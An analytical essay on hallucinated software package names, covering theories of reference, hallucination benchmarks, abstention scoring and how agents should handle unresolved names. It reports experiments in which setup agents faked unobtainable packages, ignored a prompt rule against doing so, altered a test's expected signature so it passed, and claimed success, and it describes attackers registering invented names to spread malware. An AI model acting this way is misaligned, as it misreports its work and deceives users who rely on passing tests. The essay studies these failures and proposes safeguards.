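A model that invents a package usually describes it too. In the earlier example, a model recommends N on 10 January for reading old spreadsheet files, and no package has that name until a stranger registers one on 15 March. Suppose the model's answer includes "N reads spreadsheet files". Something is clearly wrong with this sentence in January, but philosophers disagree over whether it is false and whether the stranger could make it true.

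### False, or neither true nor false

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, asked what to make of "the present King of France is bald" when France has no king. He argued that a phrase like "the King of France" has no meaning by itself, though whole sentences containing it do. "The father of Charles II was executed" means that exactly one man fathered Charles II and that he was executed. If nobody fits the phrase, or several people do, the sentence is false. The paper leaves out proper names, but Cohen (2008), in *Russell*, notes that Russell would have treated them the same way.

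For N, the obvious description is "the package named N on PyPI". Let P(x) mean that x has the name N on PyPI, and R(x) that x reads spreadsheet files. The sentence then becomes:

∃x [P(x) ∧ ∀y (P(y) → y = x) ∧ R(x)]

The sentence means that exactly one package on PyPI is named N and that this package reads spreadsheet files. PyPI never gives two packages the same name, so there can't be more than one. The sentence is false in January because no package has that name.

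Negative sentences are trickier because they can be read in two ways. Russell observed that the King of France would appear neither on a list of everything that is bald nor on a list of everything that is not. In January, N is likewise neither among the packages that steal passwords nor among those that don't. On Russell's solution, "N does not steal passwords" is false if it means that there is a package N and that it doesn't steal passwords. If it only denies that there is a package N that steals passwords, it is true, though it would be an odd thing to tell a user as reassurance.

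P. F. Strawson rejected Russell's analysis. *Strawson on Referring* explains that he thought describing a thing presupposes having referred to it. If the reference fails, nothing has been described, and the question of truth or falsity does not arise. Strawson also held that people refer by using an expression on a particular occasion, and that the expression alone does not refer. So the sentence about N can be neither true nor false in January, but true or false when somebody uses it in April to talk about the stranger's package.

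According to Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, Russell called the choice between "false" and "neither" "purely a verbal question". But the choice makes some difference to a standard of truthfulness. On Strawson's view, such sentences are neither true nor false, so a rule against false statements would let a model describe any number of nonexistent packages. A rule that requires true statements excludes these descriptions on either view, so the dispute then matters much less.

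Braun shares Mill's view that the meaning of a name is just its bearer. On this view, "Numpy handles arrays" expresses a structured proposition with numpy itself in the subject position. If the name is empty, nothing fills that position. *Braun Defended* (Walters 2011) writes the proposition expressed by the sentence about N as ⟨{}, reads spreadsheet files⟩, where the empty brackets mark the gap. Braun counts a proposition of this form as true only if one object fills the subject position and has the property, and as false otherwise. Other philosophers accept gappy propositions but deny that they have a truth value, because the predicate has nothing to describe.

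One consequence is that empty names all contribute nothing to the proposition, so if one model writes that N reads spreadsheet files and another writes that pyeawr does, they have expressed the same proposition. Walters points out that a name could contribute something besides its bearer, which would make the propositions different, but Braun does not accept that.

Sainsbury also calls the sentence false, but thinks its meaning is complete. Classical logic assumes that every name has a bearer, and "free" logics drop this assumption. Barker (2007), in a review of Sainsbury's book *Reference without Referents* (2005), distinguishes three kinds. In positive free logic, a sentence like "Vulcan is Vulcan" is true. In Fregean free logic, no sentence with an empty name has a truth value. Sainsbury adopts negative free logic, in which simple sentences with empty names are false.

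On this approach, a rule gives the meaning of the name: for every x, "N" refers to x if and only if x is N. In classical logic this rule would imply that N exists, but Sainsbury notes that in negative free logic it does not. The rule sets a condition that nothing happens to meet. A simple sentence is then false if the name has no referent or if the referent lacks the property, as García Ramírez (2016) puts it in *No Reference Without Referents*. Since "N" and "pyeawr" have different rules, Sainsbury can also say that the two models made different claims.

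The account has some awkward results. Dumitru and Kroon (2008) explain in a critical review, *What to Say When There Is Nothing to Talk About*, that Sainsbury wants "Vulcan doesn't exist" to be literally true. It is true if the negation applies to the whole sentence. But "Vulcan is non-existent" ascribes a property to Vulcan, so on this account it is false, which Barker finds hard to believe. In a security report written in this logic, "N is safe" and "N is dangerous" would both be false in January, so a reader who learned that the first was false could not infer the second.

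In January, when PyPI has no package by that name, the registry view doesn't settle whether the sentence is false, as Russell's account implies, or neither true nor false, as Strawson's does.

### How a sentence can become true later

If "N exists" means that PyPI has a package with that name, the choice of theory makes no difference, because the claim is about a string of letters. The claim is false on 14 March and becomes true once the stranger uploads the package to steal passwords. The user's README repeats the model's advice, so its claim that the package exists also becomes true, without anybody editing it. The model still had no better grounds for the claim than it would have had for any other plausible name.

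Registering a name can also make a true sentence false. On Russell's second reading, "N does not steal passwords" was true in January but became false when the stranger uploaded the package.

Suppose an honest programmer had registered N and published a program that does read spreadsheet files. The table shows what each view implies about the sentence "N reads spreadsheet files" in the model's original answer and in a saved copy that someone reads after the registration.

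| View | When the model writes it | In a saved copy, after the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, with "N" as "the package named N on PyPI" | False | True |
| Strawson | Neither | Neither, unless the reader uses "N" for the new package |
| Braun | False | False, unless the name has come to refer to the new package |
| Sainsbury (2005) | False | False, because the old use of the name stays empty |
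| Registry view, at the time of reading | No package to describe | True |

For Russell, the sentence is a general claim about whatever package has the name, and the programmer has made that claim true. For Braun, the January sentence expressed a proposition with a gap in it, so a true sentence about the new package expresses a different proposition. Walters says that Braun can treat Vulcan the same way, and cites Kripke's argument about unicorns. Barker reports that in Sainsbury's 2005 book, a practice of using a name is either tied to one particular bearer or essentially empty. Sainsbury's later paper, which allows names to change their reference, would give a less definite answer.

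Someone deciding whether to install N today needs to know about today's package, so Russell's reading is useful to them. But it is a poor way to judge the model, because the assessment of an old answer would depend on what strangers did after the model gave it.

### Judging the answer when the model gives it

Churilov avoids this problem by judging each name as of when the model generated it. If the package was created only after the model's answer, he counts the name as invented, even if the package is now popular. When he sent questions in batches, he knew only when each batch began and ended, so he labelled a name "unknown" if its package was created in between.

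The rule depends on reliable creation dates. PyPI's creation date is that of the earliest upload still visible, which may be later than the true date if the owner has deleted older files. Some removed malware has no creation date. So far the rule has changed few verdicts, since people rarely register invented names, but it can matter more the longer a researcher waits before checking.

Churilov's rule fixes the time at which to judge truth, but it doesn't require the model to have had any reason to believe that the package existed. Suppose a programmer registered a package in March 2026, after a model's training had ended, and the model produced the name by chance in April. The name counts as real, although the model could not have learned it. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, mention that a model could likewise invent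 a paper title that turns out to exist, but they found such cases to be quite rare.

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early attempt to set standards for what AI systems say, considers both truth and evidence. It calls a system honest if it avoids asserting anything it does not believe, and truthful if it mostly avoids stating falsehoods. It focuses especially on "negligent" falsehoods, which are statements that the system could feasibly have recognized as unacceptably likely to be false. A lie, by contrast, is a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little regard for its truth.

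A model that believed N existed would be honest but not truthful. The definition of negligence is more useful for invented names because it depends on how likely a statement was to be false. A model that guessed N was negligent even if a stranger happened to register the name an hour earlier. If a model recommends a package an hour after its owner deleted it, the model has said something false but has not been negligent, at least if it had no way to check.

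What a model can check depends partly on its tools. Looking up a package name on PyPI takes a second, so a model with internet access has little reason to guess. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether models could recognize their own inventions without looking anything up. They had each model produce 1,000 computer science reference titles and used exact-match web searches to decide which were real. They then asked the model several times, in separate sessions, whether a given title existed or who had written it.

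The models often recalled the correct authors for real references, but for invented ones they often named different authors each time. One model gave three different sets of authors for a paper called "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", but answered yes when asked whether the paper existed. The models date from 2022 and 2023, and a model can also be consistently wrong. Still, the result suggests that a model without tools can sometimes detect that a name is doubtful, which makes inventing one harder to excuse.

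It also bears on a harsher criticism of chatbots. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech whose author doesn't care whether it is true. Some philosophers say that everything ChatGPT writes is bullshit in this sense, because developers design such models to produce convincing text, whether or not it is accurate. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also involves misleading people about what one is doing.

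This may be a fair warning about chatbots in general, but it applies as much to the advice to install numpy as to the advice to install N, so we can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones. The tests by Agrawal and colleagues also show that a model's outputs can contain information about which of its references are real. It is doubtful that this amounts to caring about the truth, but developers can use the information.

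### Testing models on things that do not exist

Researchers can also invent a name themselves and ask a model about it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for invented content, includes two groups of such questions. For the first 8,000, the researchers mixed words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and checked databases to make sure that no such thing was listed. One question asks about an animal called "Penapis lusitanica". For the other 1,950, two models proposed names for businesses, events and products, a third model combined them, and the researchers kept the names for which a web search found nothing. One of these questions asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse.

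Another model then checked whether each answer treated the thing as real, and its results matched human judgments in about 95 percent of cases. Averaged over the two methods, Llama-3.1-405B treated 7 percent of the nonexistent things as real, GPT-4o 42 percent and a small Mistral model 86 percent. All 13 models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

If somebody opens a bookstore called Storyhouse in Hong Kong, a model that has read about the shop and describes it correctly would fail the test, while one that denies its existence would pass. Bang and colleagues generate new names for each evaluation, mainly to keep the questions out of training data. This also reduces the risk that someone will start using a name between the check and the test, because little time passes between them. The initial check can also overlook something that already exists, since a species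 may be missing from the database and a small shop may have no website.

Names that appear in the paper pose another problem, because a model trained on it could learn that "Storyhouse" is a standard example of a nonexistent shop. It would then pass a test by remembering the example, and might keep denying that the shop exists after it has opened.

Bang and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user has supplied, and a factual error if it is wrong about the world. For example, a model whose training ended in September 2023 might say in late 2024 that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. This is a factual error, because Paris had hosted the Games since then, but it is not a hallucination.

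Suppose that in 2025 a model made up a description of a bookstore called Storyhouse, and in 2026 a shop matching the description opened. The old answer would now be accurate, but it was still a hallucination because nothing in the model's training data had supported it. It therefore makes sense to report accuracy and support separately. Users need to know whether an answer is true when they act on it, and developers need to know whether the training data supported it.

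### Scoring a doubtful package name

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame invented facts partly on the statistics of training. A model that generates only valid text must in effect be able to tell valid text from plausible errors. They prove that a model's rate of errors after its first stage of training is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify examples from an even mix of the two. If a model would misclassify 5 percent of real and made-up package names, for instance, about 10 percent of the names it produces would be made up. (The bound is lower if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, or if plausible false names don't greatly outnumber real ones.)

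The proof assumes a fixed division between valid text and errors. When somebody registers N, the name moves from the errors to the valid text, and the measured error rate falls slightly, though the model has not changed.

Later training could teach the model to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only improve the score. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

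Suppose a model thinks there is a 60 percent chance that N is a real package that reads old spreadsheet files. The expected score for recommending it is 0.6 minus 0.4 times the penalty:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a mistake | Expected score for recommending N | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | Recommend N |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | Recommend N |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |
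| 0.9 | 9 | 0.6 − 3.6 = −3.0 | "I don't know" |

A model that answers with confidence *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than the threshold *t*. Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the expected score is above zero whenever confidence exceeds two-thirds, so a model that was 70 percent sure would gain by answering, against its instructions.

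The result also depends on what the grader checks. The 60 percent might combine an 80 percent chance that N exists with a 75 percent chance that, if it does, it reads the files. A grader who only looks the name up on PyPI would reward the model whenever N exists. At a threshold of 0.75, recommending N would then have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should recommend it. A grader who tried to open a spreadsheet with N would teach the model to abstain.

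The date of the lookup matters, as it did for training on the registry's answers. At the same threshold, the stranger's upload turns a loss of 3 points into a gain of 1. Graders who want to measure the model should therefore follow Churilov's rule.

A single penalty is the same for an install command that returns an error, wasting a minute, as for one that installs malware and may expose the user's passwords. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores such differences. They say the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but that this varies too much between problems, applications and users. For package names, a high threshold seems reasonable, since a user who gets "I don't know" has to do little more than search.

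Asking a model to be careful is not enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions and building it into the scoring of the main benchmarks, so that developers have a reason to train models to respect it.

### What a recommendation says about existence

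Many answers never state that the package exists. A model may write only `pip install N`, which is a command and so neither true nor false. Counting false statements would not catch this answer, but it is still misleading, because somebody who asks how to open a file and receives this command will conclude that the package exists.

The recommendation might assert that N exists, as on Russell's analysis, which makes existence part of the sentence's meaning. It might instead presuppose that N exists, as Strawson thought. Or it might merely imply it, as "some of the tests passed" implies that others failed.

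Speakers can usually cancel a mere implication, as in "some of the tests passed, in fact all of them did". But "install N, though there is no such package" gives an instruction and then says that it can't be followed, so the instruction does more than imply that the package exists. Presuppositions also tend to survive when a sentence becomes a question or a negation. "Does N read spreadsheet files?" and "N doesn't read spreadsheet files" both normally suggest that there is such a package, even though neither asserts it. The package's existence is therefore best described as a presupposition, at least for sentences that use the name to talk about a package.

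Presuppositions are easy to miss when one tries to be cautious. Bang and colleagues quote a Claude model's answer about "Koponeniella brandegeei", a plant that does not exist. The model called it a flowering species native to Mexico and added that this was about all it could confidently provide. The judge rightly counted the answer as a failure, because the model expressed doubt about further details but not about whether the plant existed. Similarly, "I think N reads spreadsheet files" expresses doubt about what N does but not about whether N exists.

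Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the model itself asserts or presupposes anything. In their view, a chatbot's sentence can be true whether or not the chatbot has performed a speech act. They add that people who accuse a chatbot of inventing sources already assume that its words could have referred to real ones.

If they are right, we can hold a model's output to a standard of truth without deciding whether the model makes assertions. The definition of honesty in *Truthful AI* is more demanding because it applies only to a system that believes and asserts things. Negligence falls between the two, since it requires that the system could have understood the risk. Developers can measure this with the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, without settling whether the system has beliefs.

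Someone who asserts something is usually also answerable for it. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea discusses a lawyer named Lee whose brief cited a nonexistent case, "Matter of Bourguignon". The court could hold Lee responsible because lawyers have a duty to retrieve and read the decisions they cite. A model has no professional position that imposes such a duty. By the same reasoning, the user who copied the advice about N into a README on 2 February became answerable for it, because they told other people to install a package without checking that it existed.

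An honest answer in January would therefore express doubt about whether the package exists: "There may be a package called N for this, but I'm not sure it exists. I'd check PyPI before installing anything under that name." If the model can name a real package for the job, such as xlrd for old Excel files, it should recommend that and leave N out. Mentioning N, even with a warning, shows an unregistered name to more readers, one of whom might register it.

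A model that can look the name up should report what it found and when. "PyPI had no package called N on 10 January" remains true even if someone uploads one in March. After such an upload, the model could write that PyPI lists a package called N, first uploaded on 15 March, and that it has found no independent evidence that the package reads spreadsheet files.

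## What an instruction to an agent picks out

A user who reads "install N" in a chatbot's answer can still decide not to. An agent that receives the same words as an instruction will usually run something, and what it should run depends on what the user wants. The user may want something specific even in January, when no package is named N, and almost certainly doesn't want the stranger's password-stealing program that has that name in April.

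### Wanting a sloop

"I want a sloop" has two meanings, as Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, points out. There may be a certain sloop that the speaker wants, perhaps one for sale in the harbor. Or the speaker may want any sloop at all, which Quine calls "mere relief from slooplessness". Quine's terms for these readings are "relational" and "notional". Philosophers now usually call them *de re* and *de dicto*, the terms that Burgess applies to speakers' intentions in the "Madagascar" case. In logical notation, they differ in the position of ∃x, "there is an x such that":

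- De re: ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I wish that I have x)
- De dicto: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop ∧ I have x)

The difference can be large. Most people believe that there are spies, but there is nobody whom they believe to be a spy.

A de re wish needs an object, so "Ctesias is hunting unicorns" can be true only de dicto. Quine adds that someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, although neither exists. Similarly, a user who asks for N in January and a user who asks for pyeawr want different things, although neither package exists. An instruction with an empty name can therefore still guide an agent, because the wish behind it has some content even without an object.

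Quine also saw a difficulty with de re attitudes. Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy. He once saw a gray-haired man at the beach, a pillar of the community, and is sure that man is not a spy. Ralph doesn't know that both men are Bernard Ortcutt. Quine's solution is to treat de re belief as a relation between Ralph, Ortcutt and the property of being a spy, which holds however we describe Ortcutt. The drawback is that Ralph then believes of one man both that he is a spy and that he is not, though Ralph has not contradicted himself.

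By April the user who asks for N is in Ralph's position. The user wants to install N and would refuse to install a program that steals passwords, but N is that program. Defending the agent by saying that the user wanted the program would be misleading, because the user wanted it under only one description.

Quine thinks we can generally infer "Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy" from "Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy". He calls this step exportation. The step fails for an invented name, because in January there is no package for the user's wish to be about. If registering the name were enough to make the step valid, then on 15 March the user would acquire a wish about the stranger's program, which they had never heard of.

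### What "install N" can mean

A user who says "install N" may want a particular tool, whatever is named N, or whatever does the job. In the table, W(...) means the user wants what is in the brackets to happen.

| What the user wants | In symbols | In January, with no package called N | In April, with the stranger's package |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular tool | ∃x [x is a tool ∧ W(the agent installs x)] | Install the tool under its real name | The same |
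| Whatever has the name N | W(∃x [x has the name N on PyPI ∧ the agent installs x]) | Impossible | Install the stranger's package |
| Whatever does the job | W(∃x [x reads old spreadsheet files ∧ the agent installs x]) | Install some other package that reads them | The same |

Only the wish for a particular tool is de re. The programmer who recommends huggingface-cli to a colleague has this kind of wish, because they mean Hugging Face's tool specifically. A security researcher might instead tell an agent to install whatever package npm has under the name react-codeshift on an isolated computer. The registry view gives the right result for that request. Ordinary users rarely want whatever has the name, and someone with a folder of old spreadsheets probably just wants to open them.

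Even "whatever does the job" leaves conditions unstated. If the stranger's program could read spreadsheet files but also stole passwords, the user would still not want it.

Users seldom notice that the instruction has several readings, because the tool they have in mind normally has the name they use and does the job they want. An agent has to choose between the readings only when they call for different actions, and recent tests suggest that agents often choose by guessing. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting an old branch of a project. They varied how clearly the instruction identified its target, from a unique name to phrases like "the old one" that fitted several candidates. In runs where the agent acted, it did exactly what the user intended 67.9 percent of the time with the clearest targets and 8.6 percent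 of the time with the vaguest.

Agents still acted in 36 to 81 percent of the runs with the vaguest targets, depending on the model and the software around it. They were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared production system as when it would stay contained. Ji and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 with confirmation prompts switched off, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models or for agents under closer supervision. The tasks also gave agents too many possible targets, so they did not test invented names, which have none.

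### Supplying the missing package

When nothing has the name an agent is looking for, the agent can create something with that name. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small software projects whose tests needed a package that the agent had no legitimate way to get, for example because it was on a company's internal server. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. Two existing software-setup agents, Repo2Run and SetupX, faked the package in almost every early run and mostly reported success.

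In these scenarios the missing package existed, but the agent could not reach it. The user wanted that particular package, and the agent provided a different one with the same name. An attacker who registers an invented name does something similar, but in these scenarios the agent itself supplied the package.

Matter then added a rule to SetupX's prompt that forbade such replacements and told the agent to report failure instead. The agent still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs, compared with all 16 runs without the rule. In one run it quoted the rule and recognized that it should report the failure, but then reconsidered, writing that making the package was really "providing the missing dependency that the project requires". The project required the company's package, not just any package with that name. Matter cautions that such text shows what an agent wrote before acting, not necessarily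 why it acted.

Another project's test checked a signature against a secret key that was missing from the code. SetupX looked for the key, failed to guess it, invented one, and changed the expected signature in the test to match. The tests then passed, but they no longer tested anything the user cared about.

### Names that the agent supplied itself

Often the user has never mentioned the package. In a test that Park describes, OpenAI's Deep Research agent wrote a web application from a short description. When the code failed to run, the agent recommended installing starlette-reverse-proxy, which was not on PyPI. The user wanted a working application and had no wish about starlette-reverse-proxy, either de re or de dicto.

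The agent's choice therefore has only the authority that comes with the task. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, approaches this question through the law on people who act for others. Such agents must follow lawful instructions and stay within their authority, but instructions are nearly always incomplete, so they must also interpret them and use discretion. An employee whose manager asks for new office chairs may choose the shop. If that shop turns out not to exist, the employee should choose another and has no reason to wait for someone to open a shop under that name.

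An agent that invented the package name N while planning can likewise drop the name once it finds that no such package exists. The agent has authority to install a suitable package, and only its own guess suggested that N was one. A name that the user supplied deserves more weight because it is evidence of what the user wants. If the agent installs something else without telling the user, it may override a deliberate choice.

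An agent can easily lose this distinction. When it reaches step 4 of its plan, or hands that step to another agent, "install N" looks the same whoever thought of the name. The agent should therefore record where each name came from.

A user's approval does not turn the agent's guess into the user's choice. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Someone who clicks "yes" to installing N probably means "whatever you think we need". If the agent then treats the approval as evidence that N is right, the user and the agent are relying on each other. Kripke objected to this kind of circle in the case of "Gödel".

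Sometimes the user and the agent each supply half of the identifier. People tend to remember what a project is called and forget who owns it, so they ask an agent to copy a code repository by its project name alone. The agent fills in the owner, and *Beware of Agentic Botnets* found that it often gets the owner wrong. The user has a particular project in mind but hasn't said who owns it.

A user who copied N from a chatbot's answer in January may know no more than the agent about what N is supposed to be, so knowing who typed the name is also not enough to determine what it refers to.

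### Four ways to specify a package

An instruction can identify a package by its name alone, by a description of what it does, by its owner and name, or by a content hash (a fingerprint computed from the file). The table compares how these four methods work when the name is unregistered, when a stranger has registered it, when an attacker has taken over the real owner's account, and when the owner has released a new version.

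| Instruction gives | Unregistered name | Stranger's registration | Captured owner account | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare name | An error | Accepts the stranger's package | Accepts the attacker's release | Normally accepts the newest version |
| Description | Can lead to another package that fits | Accepts the stranger's package if it fits or seems to | Accepts the attacker's release if it still does the job | Accepts it if it still does the job |
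| Owner with name | An error, if the owner is real | Rejects it | Accepts the attacker's release | Accepts any version from the owner |
| Content hash | No file exists to compute it from | Rejects it, unless somebody took the hash from the stranger's file | Rejects a new malicious release | Rejects it, even if it fixes a security flaw |

Of the four, only a description helps when the name is unregistered, because it doesn't depend on the name. But the agent has to judge whether a package fits it, largely from what the publisher has written.

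The owner's name protects against strangers, provided that the agent hasn't invented the owner too, but not against an attacker who can publish as the owner. Park recounts an attack on rand-user-agent, a genuine JavaScript package with more than 45,000 weekly downloads. The attackers released versions that contained a hidden way into users' computers, and an instruction to install the real package from its usual place would have led to those versions.

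For most purposes, the best instruction describes the thing it refers to in several ways. "Install huggingface_hub, Hugging Face's package for downloading models" gives a name, an owner and a function, so an agent can notice if the package with that name has a different owner or function.

### What a hash fixes

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, called the file's hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The agent may install a file only if the file's hash matches the one in the instruction.

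Churilov's paper gives the SHA-256 hash of the plan for his study of whether people register published names, so anyone can compute the hash of the public copy and compare the two. A match shows that the public copy is the file the paper refers to, but not when he wrote the plan or whether it was a good one.

The same goes for packages. Suppose a programmer installs N on 16 March, the day after the stranger registers it, and the programmer's tools save the file's hash with the project. When others later set up the project, the hash check will succeed and ensure that they install the same malware the programmer did.

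Like a perfect chain of uses in the causal-historical theory, a hash guarantees that the last person in the chain gets what the first person picked out, but not that the first person picked out the right thing. Bagmar and Saraf (2026) make a similar point about coding agents in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. Developers can fix hashes in advance, but no one in the process checks the package's name, source or version against what the developer intended.

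Bagmar and Saraf require a secure installation to be authentic (from a trusted source), intended (the package the developer needs) and safe (without known unpatched flaws). A hash alone establishes none of these. If someone has checked a file for all three, the hash lets others rely on that check, though new flaws may be found in the file later.

A hash can also be too specific. Someone who wants numpy usually wants the package its maintainers keep improving, including future fixes. A hash ties the instruction to one file, so somebody has to update the hash with every release. A company that needs its systems to stay exactly as tested may find this worth the trouble.

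### Trying to do what the user wants

The distinction between de re and de dicto also appears in a well-known definition of AI alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do", and says he means this de dicto. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. The assistant is trying to do what the operator wants in the de dicto sense, but not in the de re sense, because it is trying to buy apples and the operator doesn't want them.

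By this definition, an agent that installs the stranger's package because it believes the user wants it is aligned but mistaken. Christiano chose the definition to separate an assistant's motives from its knowledge, because he expects the two to need different kinds of research. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, and a user who lost their passwords to the package has reason to care about both the agent's motives and its knowledge.

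His de dicto reading does not imply a de dicto reading of "install N". If the user wants a particular tool, an agent that tries to do whatever the user wants should install that tool. An agent that always installs whatever has the name is instead trying to obey the words of the instruction.

The definition is hard to apply to actual agents, as Christiano himself says of both "trying" and "what H wants". The agents in Matter's tests may have thought that the user mainly wanted the tests to pass, in which case they were aligned but mistaken. Or they may have been trying to pass the tests regardless of what the user wanted. One way to tell is to correct the belief, since an assistant that wants to please the operator will buy oranges once it learns that the operator prefers them. SetupX often went on faking the package even after its prompt said that the correct outcome was to report failure,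 which is some evidence for the second explanation. But this evidence comes from one model, Qwen3.5 Plus, which may simply have understood the rule poorly.

Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what an AI should do for someone who wants something that doesn't exist. People care about things in their own picture of the world, such as trees and other people, and some of these things may not exist. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving them what they want. The problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to those in a person's picture of it. The same problem arises on a small scale when a user believes N exists and wants it installed.

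Another part of the argument fits the faked packages even better. People want things to be a certain way, not just to look that way. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns what people value by showing them pictures of possible worlds. People rank worlds low when they see mass graves in the news, so the AI learns to keep killings out of the news. Similarly, a user takes a passing test as evidence that the software works, and an agent that fakes a package makes the test pass without making the software work.

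Package names are a much easier case than ghosts, however. The user usually wants N for some further purpose, such as reading old files, which existing software can serve. The user can also be told that N doesn't exist and change the request. Wentworth's model, an ideal reasoner who maximizes expected utility, leaves out this exchange. He considers the pointers problem the main conceptual obstacle to alignment, but missing packages give little support to that claim, since one question to the user can often solve the problem. A missing package is closer to his hard cases when nothing else will do, for example when a project needs the one package that encodes a company's own rules for insurance claims.

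### A procedure for unresolved names

Call a name *unresolved* if the agent has no evidence connecting it with the user's aim, apart from the name itself and what its owner has written about it. N is unresolved in January, when the registry returns an error, and still unresolved in April, when it returns a package. An agent that meets such a name should do the following:

1. Stop. It should not install anything under the name, create a package to fit it, or try similar spellings.
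2. State what the package was supposed to do without using its name, and note whether the name came from the user or the agent.
3. Look for software that does this in a source that neither the agent nor the name's owner wrote.
4. Ask the user, and offer what it has found.

The agent has to stop first because, if it keeps trying, it is likely to find or make something that fits the name. Stating the function replaces an instruction about N with one that existing software may satisfy. If the agent can't state the function, or only one package will do, it should go straight to the question.

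The independent source matters because a search for the name can lead back to the mistake. In one experiment in *Skills That Don't Exist*, an agent recommended a nonexistent skill, and the researchers published a harmless placeholder under its name. When they told the agent to install its recommendation, it searched the platform, found the placeholder and installed it. Searching for the skill's function in documentation older than the agent's answer would have been a better test.

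Agents can already make such comparisons in some cases. Bagmar and Saraf planted an error message that told agents to install an additional package. Every agent they tested refused, partly because the package was not on the project's own list of required packages. The same agents were much less suspicious of instructions in the project's setup files, and some warned about a package only after installing it, when its code might already have run.

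The agent might ask the spreadsheet user, "PyPI has no package called N. The documentation for pandas, a widely used data library, lists xlrd for old Excel files. Should I install xlrd, or did you have another tool in mind?" The user can answer this even without knowing where N came from. If the agent invented N itself, has found a well-documented alternative, and can install it where a mistake would do little harm, it may reasonably do so without asking and report what it did.

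Writing the procedure into a prompt may not be enough. When a simpler agent that Matter built had no safeguards, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each faked the package in all 16 runs. Adding only a tool for reporting problems made no difference, because neither model used it. Neither model faked anything in 16 runs when the prompt banned replacements, the agent had the reporting tool, and a report ended the run.

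The rest of the software around the model mattered too. The same measures reduced SetupX's faked runs from 15 in 16 to none, once the agent could report a problem as a regular tool call. In Repo2Run, 13 runs in 16 were still faked, and the faking stopped only after Matter replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing tests and removed its repeated reminders. These experiments cover only two unobtainable packages, so they show that agents can learn to stop in such cases, but not how reliably they would do so elsewhere.

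Developers can also enforce the first step with a separate program that checks packages before installation. *YUL* (2026) reports that one such program, by Bagmar and Saraf, caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios. It also reports that agents often write a package's version directly into a project's files without running an install command.

### What asking costs

Christiano thinks an aligned assistant would decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess, and how annoying the question would be. In a simple version of this, the assistant should ask when q × L is greater than c, where q is the chance that its guess is wrong, L is the loss if it is wrong, and c is the burden of asking.

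Suppose the user takes ten minutes to reply to a question. If a guess has a 5 percent chance of causing two hours of repairs, the expected loss is 0.05 × 120 = 6 minutes, so guessing saves time. If there is a 1 percent chance that the package steals passwords and the company would need 40 hours to replace them, the expected loss is 0.01 × 2,400 = 24 minutes, so the agent should ask. The probability q is the weak point because it is estimated by the same model that may have invented the name. Attackers also choose names that models are likely to invent, so the risk is highest for names that seem natural to the model.

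An agent need not ask about unresolved names often. At the rates Churilov found, an agent that asked about every invented name would interrupt the user about once in 30 to 45 answers. It would also ask some unnecessary questions about real packages that are new or private.

If agents ask much more often than that, people may stop reading the questions, as the 93 percent approval rate suggests. Agents need to ask at the right moments. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask for missing information, found that methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how well they recognized when a question was necessary. An agent's tools also affect how often it asks. Ji and colleagues found that Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in OpenAI's own Codex software and in 10.5 percent in OpenCode. They suspect the difference arises because Codex gives the model an explicit way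 to ask.

The available evidence suggests the delay is modest. On a control project that the agents could set up properly, Matter's simpler agent succeeded in every run under every set of safeguards and never raised a false alarm. Matter also cites Gomez's experiments on eight models, where a written policy and a way to report problems reduced cheating from 23.6 to 5.3 percent of runs without detectably reducing completed tasks or increasing cost.

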